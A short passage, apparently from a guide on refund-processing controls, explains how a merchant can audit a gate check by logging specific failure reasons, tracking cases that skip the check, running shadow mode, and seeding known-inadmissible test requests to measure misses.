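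The records revealed practical faults that a builder might not think to test for. Seven blocked production cases had only a generic reason attached, so nobody could tell afterwards exactly what had gone wrong. A merchant can avoid this by having the gate log the specific condition that failed. The merchant can also number every refund case when it opens, then compare the list of cases with the gate's log to find any that skipped the check.

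Before letting a new check block anything, the merchant can run it in shadow mode on real requests and investigate each refusal. This gives a good estimate of wrong refusals but little information about misses. Reviewing a random sample of accepted inputs isn't much better, because misses are rare. In the earlier example with one bad input among 932 accepted, a random sample of 100 has only an 11% chance of including it. The merchant can measure misses more efficiently by adding known inadmissible requests to the live traffic, such as expired grants for a dummy order whose refund tool can't move money, and counting how many the check accepts.
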